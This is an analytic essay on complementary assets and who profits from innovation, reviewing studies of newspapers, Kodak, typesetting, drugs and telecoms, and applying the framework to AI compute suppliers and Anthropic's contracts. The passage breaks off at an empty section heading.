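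Cozzolino and Rothaermel also cite the online course providers edX and Coursera as alliances among universities. This description fits edX, which Harvard and MIT founded, better than Coursera, a venture-backed start-up that signed up universities as partners. Their article makes predictions but does not test them, and a test would need careful definitions because an example like Coursera could be classified in two ways.

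Newspapers are a clearer case of an asset losing value. Cozzolino and Verona (2022), in *Responding to Complementary-Asset Discontinuities*, followed six Italian newspapers from 1995 to 2019. Before the internet, each had presses, a partly controlled distribution network and its own advertising sales staff. Publishers had invested in these assets over many years to suit a particular newspaper's format, colours and brand. The journalism and the presses depended on each other, so they were cospecialised.

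The internet let journalists reach readers without a press, but a press built for a newspaper still had little other use. In Teece's terms, the press moved from cospecialised to specialised. It now depended on journalism that no longer depended on it, which is the weakest position for an asset's owner. Publishers owned both the presses and the journalism, so they bore the loss themselves. In 2011, American newspapers lost ten times as much in print as they gained online, according to a figure Cozzolino and Verona quote.

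The replacement assets also changed category. In the first decade they were mostly general-purpose tools that any newspaper could obtain, such as software for managing web pages. From about 2005, more specialised platforms for distributing articles and selling advertisements replaced them. A newspaper that no longer depended on a press could therefore come to depend on a platform it did not own.

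Cozzolino and Verona found that newspapers adopted the new assets sooner when their managers believed the assets would work well with their existing journalism. Newspapers that experimented more with customers were quicker to revise their ideas about what readers valued, and experimenting with competitors and other firms helped newspapers rethink how to make money. The study covered six newspapers in one country, so it can't establish how common these patterns are.

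The same technology can affect two industries in opposite ways. The CT scanner made much of the X-ray companies' technical knowledge obsolete but left their sales and service networks intact. Cozzolino and Verona classify the scanner as a complementary-asset discontinuity for hospitals, because doctors' knowledge kept its value while the equipment they used with it did not.

### How assets influence the choice of technology

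The owner of a threatened asset can try to preserve the asset's value by backing a version of the new technology that still needs it. *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* (Wu, Wan and Levinthal, 2014) uses a mathematical model to show why this can be a sensible choice that later looks foolish.

In the model, an established firm chooses between a version of a new technology that preserves the value of its complementary assets and one that destroys it. The market prefers the second version with a probability *p* above one half. A newcomer has no such assets to protect, so it backs the version the market is more likely to prefer. After choosing, the firms decide how much to spend on research and then compete for customers.

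A firm's product quality depends on its research effort. If the firm backs the version the market rejects, its quality is multiplied by *δ*, a number between 0 and 1. If the established firm backs the version that preserves its assets and the market prefers it, its quality is multiplied by *A*, a number above 1 that represents the strength of those assets.

Suppose *p* is 0.7 and *δ* is 0.8. A rough way to see the choice is to compare the average quality that the same research effort would produce:

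- Backing the likelier version: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94
- Preserving the assets: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × *A* = 0.56 + 0.3*A*

Preserving the assets gives the higher average once *A* exceeds about 1.27. In Wu and colleagues' full calculation, which includes research spending and competition between the firms, the threshold is about 1.2. An established firm just above that threshold makes a reasonable bet by preserving its assets, but it will back the wrong version seven times out of ten.

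An established firm that backs the less likely version has a sharply lower market share than one with slightly weaker assets, which would have backed the likelier version along with the newcomer. Beyond that point, stronger assets raise the firm's share again, because the possible reward leads it to spend more on research. If its assets are strong enough, it leads the market even after backing the wrong version. A firm with assets of intermediate strength may spend more on research than the newcomer and still sell less.

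Wu and colleagues offer this as an explanation of what happened at Kodak. The company invented the first digital camera in 1975, and by the early 1990s digital technology accounted for 40% to 50% of its patents. But much of its effort went into products that kept film in use, such as its Photo CD system, which let customers take pictures on film and have a shop scan them onto a disc. This suited Kodak's film factories and its relationships with photo shops, at a time when few households had a computer or a fast internet connection. Kodak filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012.

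By 1989 Polaroid was spending 42% of its research budget on digital imaging, partly in the hope of making a digital camera that would print on its instant film. NCR, a maker of cash registers, bought one of the first computer companies in 1953. A senior engineer recalled that talk of a binary machine "scared our salesmen", and the computer company then designed a decimal one. Each firm tried to keep an existing asset cospecialised with the new technology.

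The model is of limited use for firms that can trade, because it assumes that a newcomer can't hire the established firm's assets and that the established firm can't license the newcomer's technology. Many firms do both. The model also treats the assets as fixed. Kodak's history does not fit it perfectly either, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because the company invested early and heavily in the electronic sensors that replaced film. Other researchers put more weight on managers' beliefs. Polaroid's managers, for example, were convinced that a camera company should make its money by selling film, though an outsider would find it hard to tell that conviction from a calculated bet.

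### How far a firm can choose

IBM, Microsoft and Kodak all influenced which assets their products depended on, but none had a free choice. Kodak could favour film, but it couldn't stop customers from buying computers. IBM faced the American government's antitrust case, which ran from the end of the 1960s to the early 1980s. Werbach (2020), in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, argues that the Justice Department's efforts to restrain IBM helped create independent markets for software and personal computers. IBM was still a defendant when it launched the PC, so buying or squeezing its software suppliers would have carried legal risk.

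A large firm may be able to change an industry's architecture and later reverse the change. *Agency, Structure, and the Dominance of OEMs* (Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae, 2015) examines the car industry from 1997 to 2007. Both strong and weak carmakers promoted a plan to build cars from large modules that outside suppliers would design and make. When the costs and risks became clear, they abandoned the plan and regained control.

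The carmakers succeeded where IBM had failed with the PS/2. Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae attribute this to features of the industry that had drawn little attention beforehand. One plausible difference is that PC buyers could get a complete compatible machine without IBM, whereas car buyers could not get a complete car from a dashboard maker. Dedrick and Kraemer (2008), in *Globalization of Innovation*, regard the design of the IBM PC as the key factor in shaping an industry of independent suppliers. By the time of the PS/2, those suppliers could carry on without IBM.

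Smaller firms usually have to accept the existing architecture. NTT Docomo's mobile internet service, i-mode, was very successful in Japan, where network operators strongly influenced phone design. The Dutch operator KPN offered the same service with a similar strategy and failed. In Europe, phone makers such as Nokia sold their own designs to many operators and had little reason to tailor a handset to one of them.

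## What the empirical studies found

The histories of EMI, Fisher Body and the IBM PC fit Teece's argument, but each is a single case that has other explanations. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in whole industries and in samples of several hundred firms. Most of their studies examine either established firms whose complementary assets are threatened by a new technology, or innovators that lack such assets and have to choose between licensing, selling themselves and competing.

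### Established firms and new technologies

Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, followed the makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990, as the industry moved from casting letters in hot metal to photographing them, and later to forming them digitally. Tripsas found that specialised complementary assets "played a crucial role" in protecting established makers when new technology made their engineering knowledge obsolete. Examining only how much each firm invested, or only its technical skill, would have given a misleading account of why some firms survived.

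Arora and Ceccagnoli (2006), in *Patent Protection, Complementary Assets, and Firms’ Incentives for Technology Licensing*, note that Tripsas measured these assets by font libraries, the collections of typefaces that a maker's machines could set. A typeface is a design, so its owner can adapt it to a new kind of machine, and a publisher that has always used one typeface has a reason to stay with its owner. If that is how the libraries protected their owners, the innovation depended on the fonts, since a new machine was worth less without them, while the fonts could outlast any one machine. However, Tripsas studied a single industry and so could not compare it with one where newcomers could get everything they needed from generic suppliers.

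In 1989, Will Mitchell studied which established firms entered new branches of medical imaging as they emerged. According to Rothaermel and Hill, he found that firms with specialised complementary assets were more likely to enter, and that firms with more of these assets entered sooner. This shows where managers expected their assets to be useful, but a firm can enter early and still lose money.

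Rothaermel and Hill compared four industries that needed different kinds of complementary assets. Each went through one major technological change between 1972 and 1997, in which newcomers brought in a technology that made much of the established firms' technical knowledge obsolete.

In two of the industries, the newcomers could reach customers through generic assets. Independent retailers sold personal computers, and independent dealers sold the steel that small mills made from scrap in electric arc furnaces. In the other two, the newcomers needed assets that established firms owned. Biotechnology firms needed the drug companies' sales forces and regulatory experience, and mobile phone companies needed the established telephone companies' switching networks.

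Rothaermel and Hill measured the established firms' profits as a percentage of shareholders' equity and as a percentage of total assets. They allowed for the season, the growth of the economy and the concentration of the industry. For each series they then looked for the date at which the trend changed most sharply:

| Industry and new technology | Assets needed | Year the trend changed | Change in return on equity | Change in return on assets |
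|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers (PC) | Generic | 1983 | −0.89 | −0.38 |
| Steel (electric arc furnace) | Generic | 1981 | −1.54 | −0.23 |
| Drugs (biotechnology) | Specialised | 1986 for equity, 1985 for assets | +0.38 | +0.11 |
| Telecommunications (mobile phones) | Specialised | 1985 for equity, 1988 for assets | +0.26 | +0.34 |

All eight changes go in the direction the theory predicts. The last is only weakly significant and, unlike the others, comes from annual rather than quarterly figures.

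The signs of these figures are better evidence than their sizes, because the sizes are harder to interpret. Rothaermel and Hill call the variable behind the figures an indicator, which suggests a one-off shift in the level of profit. But their formula counts the time since the break, which would make each figure a change per quarter. The computer makers' return on equity would then have been about 36 percentage points below its old trend after ten years, which is hard to believe.

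Other facts about the four industries support this. After the change, drug companies formed an average of 78 alliances a year and telephone companies 53, compared with five for computer makers and six for steel makers. By the end of the 1990s, established drug companies were marketing seven of the ten best-selling biotechnology drugs and keeping about half of the revenue, although they had developed none of them. The small steel mills, which did not need the older companies, went from nothing to half of American steel sales in thirty years.

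Rothaermel and Hill also compared firms within the industries. Where the assets were specialised, research spending was more strongly linked to later profits. They explain this by saying that newcomers prefer partners who understand the new technology. Where the assets were generic, established firms had little to offer a partner, so it mattered more whether they had enough cash to buy a newcomer outright. The cash result held up when profit was measured by return on equity, but it failed the stricter tests for return on assets.

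The study's main weakness is that it covers only two industries of each kind, so anything else that helped drug and telephone companies in the 1980s could have produced the same result. The American government broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984, a year before the upturn in telecommunications. Drug companies were also still earning a great deal from traditional chemical drugs. Rothaermel and Hill acknowledge both problems. The federal appeals court for patent cases, set up in 1982, also strengthened patents, which may have helped drug companies in particular.

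### Start-ups that choose between cooperating and competing

Gans and Stern first tested their argument that cooperation saves a start-up the cost of duplicate assets in a working paper with David Hsu, *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?* (Gans, Hsu and Stern, 2000). They surveyed start-ups that had received either venture capital or a federal research grant for small businesses, and analysed 118 projects that had reached the market.

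A start-up counted as cooperating if it earned its revenue from the project by licensing or selling intellectual property, or if another company had bought the start-up. More than a third of the projects met this definition. The share was over half in biotechnology and just over a fifth in industrial equipment.

Gans and colleagues measured the cost of the assets by asking executives to rate the importance of controlling manufacturing, distribution, brand development and servicing from one to five. They reasoned that executives would rate an asset highly if they thought their firm could obtain it at a reasonable cost, so they counted a start-up as facing high costs if it gave none of the four assets a five. These start-ups were about 18 percentage points more likely to cooperate than the others. Start-ups with at least one patent on the technology were 23 percentage points more likely to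 cooperate than those without one. The chance of cooperation was under 15% for start-ups with no patent and low costs, and over 55% for those with a patent and high costs.

The result for patents is easier to trust than the result for assets. An executive might give distribution a low rating because any wholesaler could do the job, meaning the asset is generic and cheap to obtain, which is the opposite of what the researchers inferred. A low rating could also result from cooperation. An inventor who has licensed a product to a large company will naturally say that controlling distribution was not important to its earnings, because the licensee handled it.

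The sample also leaves out start-ups that never reached the market. Gans and colleagues point out that high asset costs also weaken a start-up's bargaining position, so some start-ups may give up instead of cooperating. A study of successful projects can't show how often this happens.

Later accounts of this finding differ. In 2000 the three researchers called it robust. The journal version, Gans, Hsu and Stern (2002), has the same title and includes the cost of entering the market among its hypotheses, but its summary gives no separate result for that cost. Arora and Ceccagnoli cited the article as evidence that start-ups ally with established firms more often where assets are costly to acquire. Seven years later Ceccagnoli, writing with Hicks, called the article's result on complementary assets "inconclusive".

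### Patents and licensing

Stronger patents make licensing safer, because an inventor can show an invention to a potential buyer with less risk that the buyer will copy it. They also make it more profitable for the inventor to sell the product instead of licensing the invention. Arora and Ceccagnoli expected this second effect to be larger for firms with specialised assets, because these firms can profit more from a market when a patent keeps rivals out.

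They used Carnegie Mellon University's 1994 survey of industrial research laboratories in the United States. Their sample was 757 business units that did some manufacturing. They measured patent strength by the share of innovations that a unit reported patents had protected effectively, and licensing by the share of research projects that the unit undertook partly to earn licence fees. They classed a unit as having specialised assets if its research and production staff talked face to face every day. About half of the units did.

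Arora and Ceccagnoli estimate that making patents effective for a further 50% of a firm's innovations would raise the share of its research aimed at licensing by about 5.5 percentage points if the firm lacks specialised assets, and by about 2.5 points if it has them. Both changes are substantial, since the average share in the sample was only 6%.

Firms with specialised assets also patented more when patents were stronger, but they licensed a smaller proportion of what they patented. The same increase in patent strength would lower that proportion by about nine percentage points. Arora and Ceccagnoli found no clear change for firms without such assets. This difference may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether patents encourage licensing. Studies of start-ups, which seldom have specialised assets, tended to find a stronger effect than studies of multinational companies.

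Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a firm that plans to license its inventions has less reason to make its researchers work closely with its factory. To address this, Arora and Ceccagnoli used only the variation in daily contact predicted by whether the laboratory was near a production plant. They assumed that a firm settles the location of its laboratory long before it makes decisions about licensing. This changed the estimated gains from 5.5 and 2.5 points to about 4.5 and 3. The first gain was still larger, but by much less, and the estimates were less precise. The assumption about location would also be wrong if firms built laboratories beside factories because they never intended to license.

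The survey recorded what firms intended to license, not the licences they sold, and it measured assets by the contact between two departments of one firm. It is therefore good evidence of how owning closely linked assets affects a firm's use of patents, but it doesn't show what an outside owner of the assets could charge.

### Moving a technology into another company

In two later papers, Ceccagnoli and other co-authors examined the transfer of technology between companies. *The Cost of Integrating External Technologies* (Ceccagnoli and Jiang, 2013) added a cost that Gans and colleagues had left out, that of fitting a new technology into the buyer's own products and factories. This is harder if the buyer's research and production depend closely on each other.

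They describe the gain from a licence as the total profit with a licence minus the total profit if the two firms compete. In words, the gain is:

profit with one seller − combined profits of two rival sellers − negotiating costs + cost of the assets the inventor needn't build + cost of the rival technology the established firm needn't develop − buyer's remaining cost of fitting the technology in

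Cospecialisation makes the complementary assets more costly to build, which favours licensing. However, it also raises the cost of integrating the technology, which discourages licensing. A supplier that is good at transferring its know-how can reduce the integration cost.

Suppose a single seller would earn 100, two rivals would earn 40 each, and negotiating would cost each side 2. The established firm would have to spend 10 on a rival technology. If research and production are loosely linked, the inventor's assets would cost 20 and integrating the technology would cost 30. If they are cospecialised, these costs rise to 35 and 60.

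| | Supplier can remove 20% of the fitting cost | Supplier can remove 80% of the fitting cost |
|---|---|---|
| Loosely linked | Gain of 22 | Gain of 40 |
| Cospecialised | Gain of 13 | Gain of 49 |

Cospecialisation therefore makes a licence less attractive if the supplier transfers know-how poorly and more attractive if the supplier transfers it well. Gans and colleagues' argument about avoiding duplicate assets applies only to suppliers that transfer know-how well.

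Ceccagnoli and Jiang tested this by following 519 American firms, each with fewer than 500 employees and at least 15 recent patents, from 1996 to 2007. They measured a supplier's skill by its past joint development projects with other companies. They again used the Carnegie Mellon survey to measure cospecialisation, as the share of laboratories in the buyer's industry whose researchers talked daily with production or marketing staff.

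In an industry with average cospecialisation, 1% more development experience was associated with 3.7% more licences, compared with 6.7% more in an industry one standard deviation above the average. Cospecialisation alone had no detectable effect on licensing. This is consistent with a model in which cospecialisation both encourages and discourages licensing, but the estimate was so imprecise that it would be consistent with almost any model.

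The figures rest on very few events, because joint development experience rose in only 57 of the sample's 1,178 pairs of a firm and an industry where it might license. Among those 57, the share with at least one licence in a year rose from 3.5% at the start to 22.8% at the end, compared with a rise from 1.9% to 4.7% among the rest. Ceccagnoli and Jiang also found that experience mattered more in industries where buyers spent little time following outside research. This effect overlapped so much with the effect of cospecialisation that they couldn't estimate the two together. The effect they attribute to cospecialisation may therefore partly reflect buyers who were bad at learning.

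Ceccagnoli and Hicks used the same kind of industry measure to study a wider range of ways to commercialise a technology. Their data cover 2,952 events from 1996 to 2002 in which 549 firms launched a product, licensed a technology, put it into a joint venture or sold the company. They expected cospecialisation to favour selling the company over competing alone, licensing or forming a joint venture, because a sale avoids both hold-up and duplicate assets.

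Their results support this. Firms in more cospecialised industries were more likely to sell themselves than to compete, license or form a joint venture. They were also more likely to compete than to license or form a joint venture, which suggests that the hazards of a contract outweighed the savings. Firms with strong marketing, measured by their trademarks, preferred licences and joint ventures to selling themselves.

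The size of these effects is uncertain. Ceccagnoli and Hicks report that a 1% rise in cospecialisation raises the probability of competing by 5.4% and of a sale by 2%, and lowers the probability of licensing by 1.4% and of a joint venture by 1.7%. These figures can't all be right, because a firm must choose one of the four options, so the changes in probability have to add up to zero.

The result for company sales also depends on few cases. Product launches made up 86% of the events, and company sales were only 8% of the remainder, about 33 in all. The database included only firms still independent in the first half of 2003, so it probably missed many that had been sold before then.

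### The problem of measuring one-way and two-way dependence

Teece separated specialised assets from cospecialised ones, but these studies don't test whether the difference matters. Rothaermel and Hill treat the two as one category, so they nominally compare generic assets with the other two types combined.

Rothaermel and Hill actually compare two generic cases with two cases of innovation-side dependence, in which the asset's owner is in the strongest position. A drug company's sales force can sell chemical drugs as well as biotechnology drugs, and switching networks carried ordinary calls before mobile phones existed. Rothaermel and Hill even say that the networks could handle mobile calls without additional investment. In both industries, the newcomers depended on the asset much more than the asset depended on them. The study has no case like the shoe mould or the petrochemical plant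 built around another company's process.

Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel also merge the categories, and Arora and Ceccagnoli use the term "specialised assets" throughout. In 2013 Ceccagnoli and two co-authors used answers to the same survey question, with marketing staff added, to measure cospecialised assets. The new name doesn't make the measure any better at showing the direction of dependence. Researchers and production engineers may talk every day because each new product has to suit the factory, because the factory has to retool for each new product, or for both reasons, and we can't tell which from how often they talk.

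| Study | How it identifies the assets | What this shows about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Rothaermel and Hill | The researchers' own judgement about each industry | Whether newcomers need what established firms own |
| Gans and colleagues | Start-up executives' ratings of four assets | The start-up's difficulty in obtaining them, at best |
| Arora and Ceccagnoli | Daily contact between research and production in one business unit | Closeness, without direction |
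| Ceccagnoli and Jiang; Ceccagnoli and Hicks | Share of laboratories in an industry with daily contact | Closeness, without direction, averaged over an industry |

None of these measures records what the asset's owner would lose if the innovator left. The last two also give every firm and asset in an industry the same score, so a shoe factory's moulds would score the same as its general-purpose machines.

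The omission matters because merging the categories can hide large differences. In the earlier bargaining example, the owner received 10 for a generic asset, 45 with innovation-side dependence, 5 with asset-side dependence and 40 for a cospecialised asset. A researcher whose sample had equal numbers of the last three kinds would find an average payment of 30 and conclude that specialised assets earn three times as much as generic ones. If eight out of ten assets instead had asset-side dependence, like the shoe mould, and the other two were one of each remaining kind, the average would be 12.5, and the researcher might conclude that specialisation hardly matters. Both researchers would have measured correctly without learning which side was dependent.

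A better study would apply the switching test to both sides of a deal. Under the equal-split rule, the owner's payment should rise by 5 for every extra 10 the innovator would lose by switching, and fall by 5 for every extra 10 the owner would lose. Bargaining skill would change the amounts but not the directions. Payments that rose with both losses would be evidence against the bargaining account.

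Klein, Crawford and Alchian's informal comparison of newspaper and book publishers comes closest to such a test. In both industries, a press built for one publisher can leave the printer dependent on that publisher, so the two differ mainly in how much the publisher needs that particular press. But the comparison shows only who owned the presses, not how printers and publishers divided the profit.

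### Famous failures and circular arguments

Much of the interest in complementary assets comes from stories about innovators who lost out to competitors. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel list eight of them, including EMI, Royal Crown, Bowmar, the jet maker De Havilland and the video-recorder company Ampex, and ask why this happens "so frequently". Because the list includes only failures, it can't show how often innovators fail or why.

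Studying only innovators who lost their market to an imitator can make a lack of specialised assets look like the cause even when the assets made no difference. Suppose that 80 out of 100 innovators lack such assets, and that a tenth of innovators lose their market whether they have them or not. Eight of the ten losers will then lack the assets, which will look like a strong pattern unless the study also covers the other 90 innovators.

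Some names on the list don't fit the explanation well. MITS, an early maker of personal computers, lost to IBM but also to Apple, which had started in a garage. Xerox lost the market for graphical computer interfaces to Apple and Microsoft, although it was a large company with its own sales force. A record of every entrant, like the one for CT scanners, is better evidence than a list of losers.

The larger samples reduce this problem but don't remove it. Rothaermel and Hill chose industries with well-documented technological upheavals, so their sample misses quiet changes that established firms absorbed easily. Ceccagnoli's samples from 2013 contain only firms with at least 15 patents in about five years, the innovators for which patents are likely to work best.

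Circular reasoning is a more serious danger. A researcher who knows which firms profited can usually find an asset they owned and call it specialised, which makes the claim that owners of specialised assets profit true by definition.

Retail distribution for personal computers shows how easily this could happen. Rothaermel and Hill class it as generic, whereas Teece regarded it as scarce. If the old computer makers had prospered in the 1980s, a researcher could have pointed to their influence over retailers and put the industry in the other category. Rothaermel and Hill also take the large number of alliances in drugs and telecommunications as a sign that they classified those industries correctly. But the theory itself predicts frequent alliances, so they aren't independent evidence for the classification.

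Rothaermel and Hill admit that they classified the assets by judgement, and they recommend objective measures for future work. They say nobody can classify the assets before a new technology exists, but that it becomes possible soon afterwards. For example, they think an observer in 1973, when researchers published the breakthrough in recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms), might have foreseen that biotechnology would change how firms discovered drugs but not how they sold them.

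Many biotechnology companies tried to become complete drug companies and gave up. According to Arora and Ceccagnoli, Genentech and Amgen appear to have succeeded, so established drug companies' sales and regulatory assets were hard but not impossible to replace.

The survey measures largely avoid circularity, because the Carnegie Mellon researchers asked about daily contact without regard to who later made money. But the studies that use these measures explain whether firms license, merge or compete, not how much of the gain each side keeps. Rothaermel and Hill study profits, but in only four industries, which they classified themselves.

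## Chips, cloud capacity and AI model developers

Rothaermel and Hill classified their four industries when they already knew how profits had turned out. Azoulay and colleagues applied Teece's ideas to the AI industry in 2024, when most of its revenue was still to come, so their forecast can be checked against later results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $386 million that year, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it had revenue of $17.0 billion.

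Azoulay and colleagues describe the AI industry as four layers. The bottom layer is compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run AI models. The next two are training data and then foundation models, and the top layer is the applications that customers use.

### The forecast

Patents may do little to protect foundation models. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017. Much of what developers have added since may be too abstract to patent, and the field changes faster than patent offices can examine applications. Developers rely on secrecy instead. They can withhold the details of their training data and a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Some of their knowledge, such as a feel for which settings will work, is mostly learned on the job.

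For the time being, in their judgement, secrecy and craft gave the pioneers a fairly tight appropriability regime. But they did not expect it to keep capable rivals out for long, because engineers change employers and secrets leak. The lasting protection would come from complementary assets, of which they list six:

1. the compute environment for training, including chips, software and networks
2. the capacity to run a finished model for its users
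3. safety and governance procedures
4. benchmarks for measuring how good a model is
5. large quantities of training data, especially data that are not public
6. data network effects, in which users' corrections and ratings improve a model and so attract more users

The forecast was that incumbents' control of these assets would concentrate the industry and limit newcomers to building applications, much as phone app makers have to work within Apple's and Google's systems.

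The industry is concentrated. As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the leading models. Whether incumbents have confined the newcomers depends on who counts as an incumbent, a word Azoulay and colleagues use loosely. If it includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already ahead in 2024, the forecast has held. If it means the large technology companies that owned data centres and sold cloud services, two of the three leaders are newcomers that the incumbents did not confine. Azoulay and colleagues also allowed that the most important assets might not be visible yet, in which case firms outside the current set could end up in control, though the industry would still be an oligopoly.

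The forecast is less informative about newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which lead in models but pay a large part of their revenue to the incumbents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of signed AI computing contracts by the stock-news site AIStockWire, attributes $730.4 billion to OpenAI and $671.5 billion to Anthropic. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon are to supply most of the total.

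### Which of the six assets has a powerful owner?

For several of the six assets, the switching test is easy to apply because the developer has no outside partner to lose. It writes its own safety procedures, many benchmarks are public, and user feedback comes through its own product.

Azoulay and colleagues argue that strict safety rules would strengthen the leading AI developers, as Europe's privacy regulation appears to have strengthened the leading providers of web services. That may be right, but the advantage would come from large firms spreading the cost of compliance over more customers, not from any asset owner gaining bargaining power over a developer.

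Some training data are free, such as the Protein Data Bank, which biologists built over decades with public money. Publishers own other collections, and courts have been deciding whether developers need a licence to train on them. A developer that can't agree terms with one newspaper can train on the others, and the newspaper still has its readers, so by the switching test a single archive is close to generic. That would change if developers needed licences for all copyrighted text and publishers bargained together.

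The remaining assets are compute for training models and compute for running them. Both use much the same machines, and running a model can easily take more compute than training it. Azoulay and colleagues cite an informal estimate that ChatGPT might cost more to run each week than its underlying model, GPT-4, cost to train.

| Asset | What a developer loses by changing partner | What the owner loses | Category |
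|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training and running models | Little, if its software works on several chips, but it may wait a long time for capacity | Little, while other customers are waiting | Generic, but scarce |
| One publisher's archive | Little | Little | Generic |
| Safety procedures, benchmarks, user feedback | Nothing, since these are its own or public | Nothing | No outside owner |

Azoulay and colleagues describe the dangerous kind of asset as one that is "narrowly tailored and dependent on a specific innovation, with few or no substitutes". Dependence on one innovation weakens the asset's owner, as with the shoe mould, while a lack of substitutes strengthens the owner. Compute has few or no substitutes, but it does not depend on one innovation, since the same data centre can train Claude or run another company's payroll.

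### Can anyone rent compute?

A company that sells AI software to accountants can easily rent the compute it needs, as Hydari and Muzaffar assume. But Azoulay and colleagues treat compute as a barrier for developers of foundation models. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts and main contracts when it applied to sell shares to the public. It filed its registration document, an S-1, on 26 October 2026 and amended it twice in November.

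Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic runs its work on graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and that its own software decides where each job runs. Anthropic rents capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, among others. No single chip or provider is technically indispensable, which supports classifying chips and cloud capacity as generic assets.

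Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic lost $567 million on its operations in the third quarter, after earning $974 million in the quarter before. The company attributed the change mainly to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more than comparable compute" on its multi-year contracts. It did not publish the size of the premium, but even if the premium was only 13%, the same compute at multi-year prices would have cost about $575 million less, enough to remove the loss.

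The more expensive compute was comparable, so a better fit with Anthropic's models can't explain the price difference. Scarcity explains some of it, but probably not all. Short rentals usually cost more even when compute is plentiful, because the owner risks having idle machines afterwards.

The same accounts show how much an innovator gains by renting before demand rises, as in Winter's case of the machines whose rent rises from 10 to 60. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost 251% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48% in the second quarter of 2026. According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, the company attributes the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had booked in advance. When it needed more than it had booked, it had to pay the current price, and in the third quarter compute took 58% of revenue.

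A newcomer would pay this price for all its compute, and would need a lot of it. In 2024 Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $10 billion. Two years later, Anthropic had $69.8 billion in commitments due within twelve months, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

Compute therefore keeps rivals out even though it is generic, because it is scarce and developers need so much of it. Building more data centres should lower the price and weaken this barrier, which would not happen if each developer's model worked in only one data centre. A newcomer would still have to raise tens of billions of dollars.

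### Who profits from the shortage

Nvidia's sales, most of them to data centres, have grown enormously since 2023, and its net income has lately been more than half of its revenue. A simple reading of Teece's categories would suggest only ordinary profits, because Nvidia's chips work for any AI developer.

Scarcity is one reason for these profits, but Nvidia's chips are also very good, and many developers have written their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which it supports only on its own hardware. A developer whose software needs CUDA depends on Nvidia in particular, because changing supplier would mean rewriting a good deal of code. Nvidia's customers range from those that could hardly leave to those, like Anthropic, that already use other chips, and its profit figures do not show how much comes from each.

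Memory chips are a clearer example, because one maker's memory is usually a close substitute for another's. AI data centres order so much of it that it has become scarcer and more expensive for phone and computer makers.

Phone makers face more competition for memory from richer customers, but none has become more dependent on a particular supplier. The buyers who can pay least, such as the makers of cheap phones, are likely to drop out first. Memory makers are much like the owners of scarce machines in the earlier example, who earned 60 instead of 10 although no customer needed any particular machine. Memory makers should lose the extra income once they or their competitors have built enough factories.

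### What a developer would lose by leaving a supplier

A developer that writes its software for one kind of chip becomes dependent on whoever sells it. This dependence is greatest with custom chips such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, because no other manufacturer sells an equivalent.

Anthropic reduced this dependence by paying to support several kinds of chip. Its system for dividing the work among them took "years of significant investment to build". Small developers have less reason to make that investment. Suppose being able to switch chips lowers a developer's compute bill by 5%. Anthropic, with a bill of nearly $10 billion a quarter, would save about $2 billion a year. A developer with a bill of $100 million a quarter would save $20 million a year, which might not cover the cost of the engineers needed to support several chips. The same chip can therefore be a generic asset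 for a large developer and a specialised one, with innovation-side dependence, for a small one.

Even a developer that can use any chip may be unable to replace a supplier quickly. In a funding announcement, Anthropic listed agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five gigawatts of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. By the switching test, Anthropic would lose heavily if Amazon pulled out, because no other provider is likely to have five gigawatts to spare. The loss would come from this shortage rather than from a need for Amazon's machines in particular.

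Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and that they may learn things about its business "that could inform their competitive strategies". The first risk is close to what Azoulay and colleagues meant by incumbents who can ration access, since a provider that wants the computing capacity for its own models may not rent it out at any ordinary price.

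### What the suppliers would lose

The suppliers vary greatly in how much they depend on Anthropic. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) divided the yearly value of each supply agreement by the supplier's revenue. The results for four suppliers appear below, with the terms of each agreement as Sean and Zinner describe them.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | How Anthropic can leave | Yearly value as a share of supplier's revenue |
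|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right | 4.1% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | Only after a similar breach by Amazon | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by mid-2033 | After a similar breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered | 2.1% |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in early 2027 | 63% |

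The three big clouds could lose Anthropic's business without much damage to their sales, but the loss would be severe for some other suppliers. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, has an agreement with Anthropic worth about $11.6 billion over seven years, and its yearly value equals 39% of Akamai's revenue. The yearly value of Anthropic's business is also 39% of revenue for Broadcom, and about 23 times revenue for Nscale, a young data-centre company.

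These percentages measure asset-side dependence poorly because they leave out what the supplier could earn from other customers. While developers are queuing for capacity, Akamai could probably rent the same machines to someone else within months and lose little, but it would lose a great deal if its customer left after the shortage ended. The suppliers' dependence is small now but could become large, and they signed their contracts with that in mind.

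### Minimum payments

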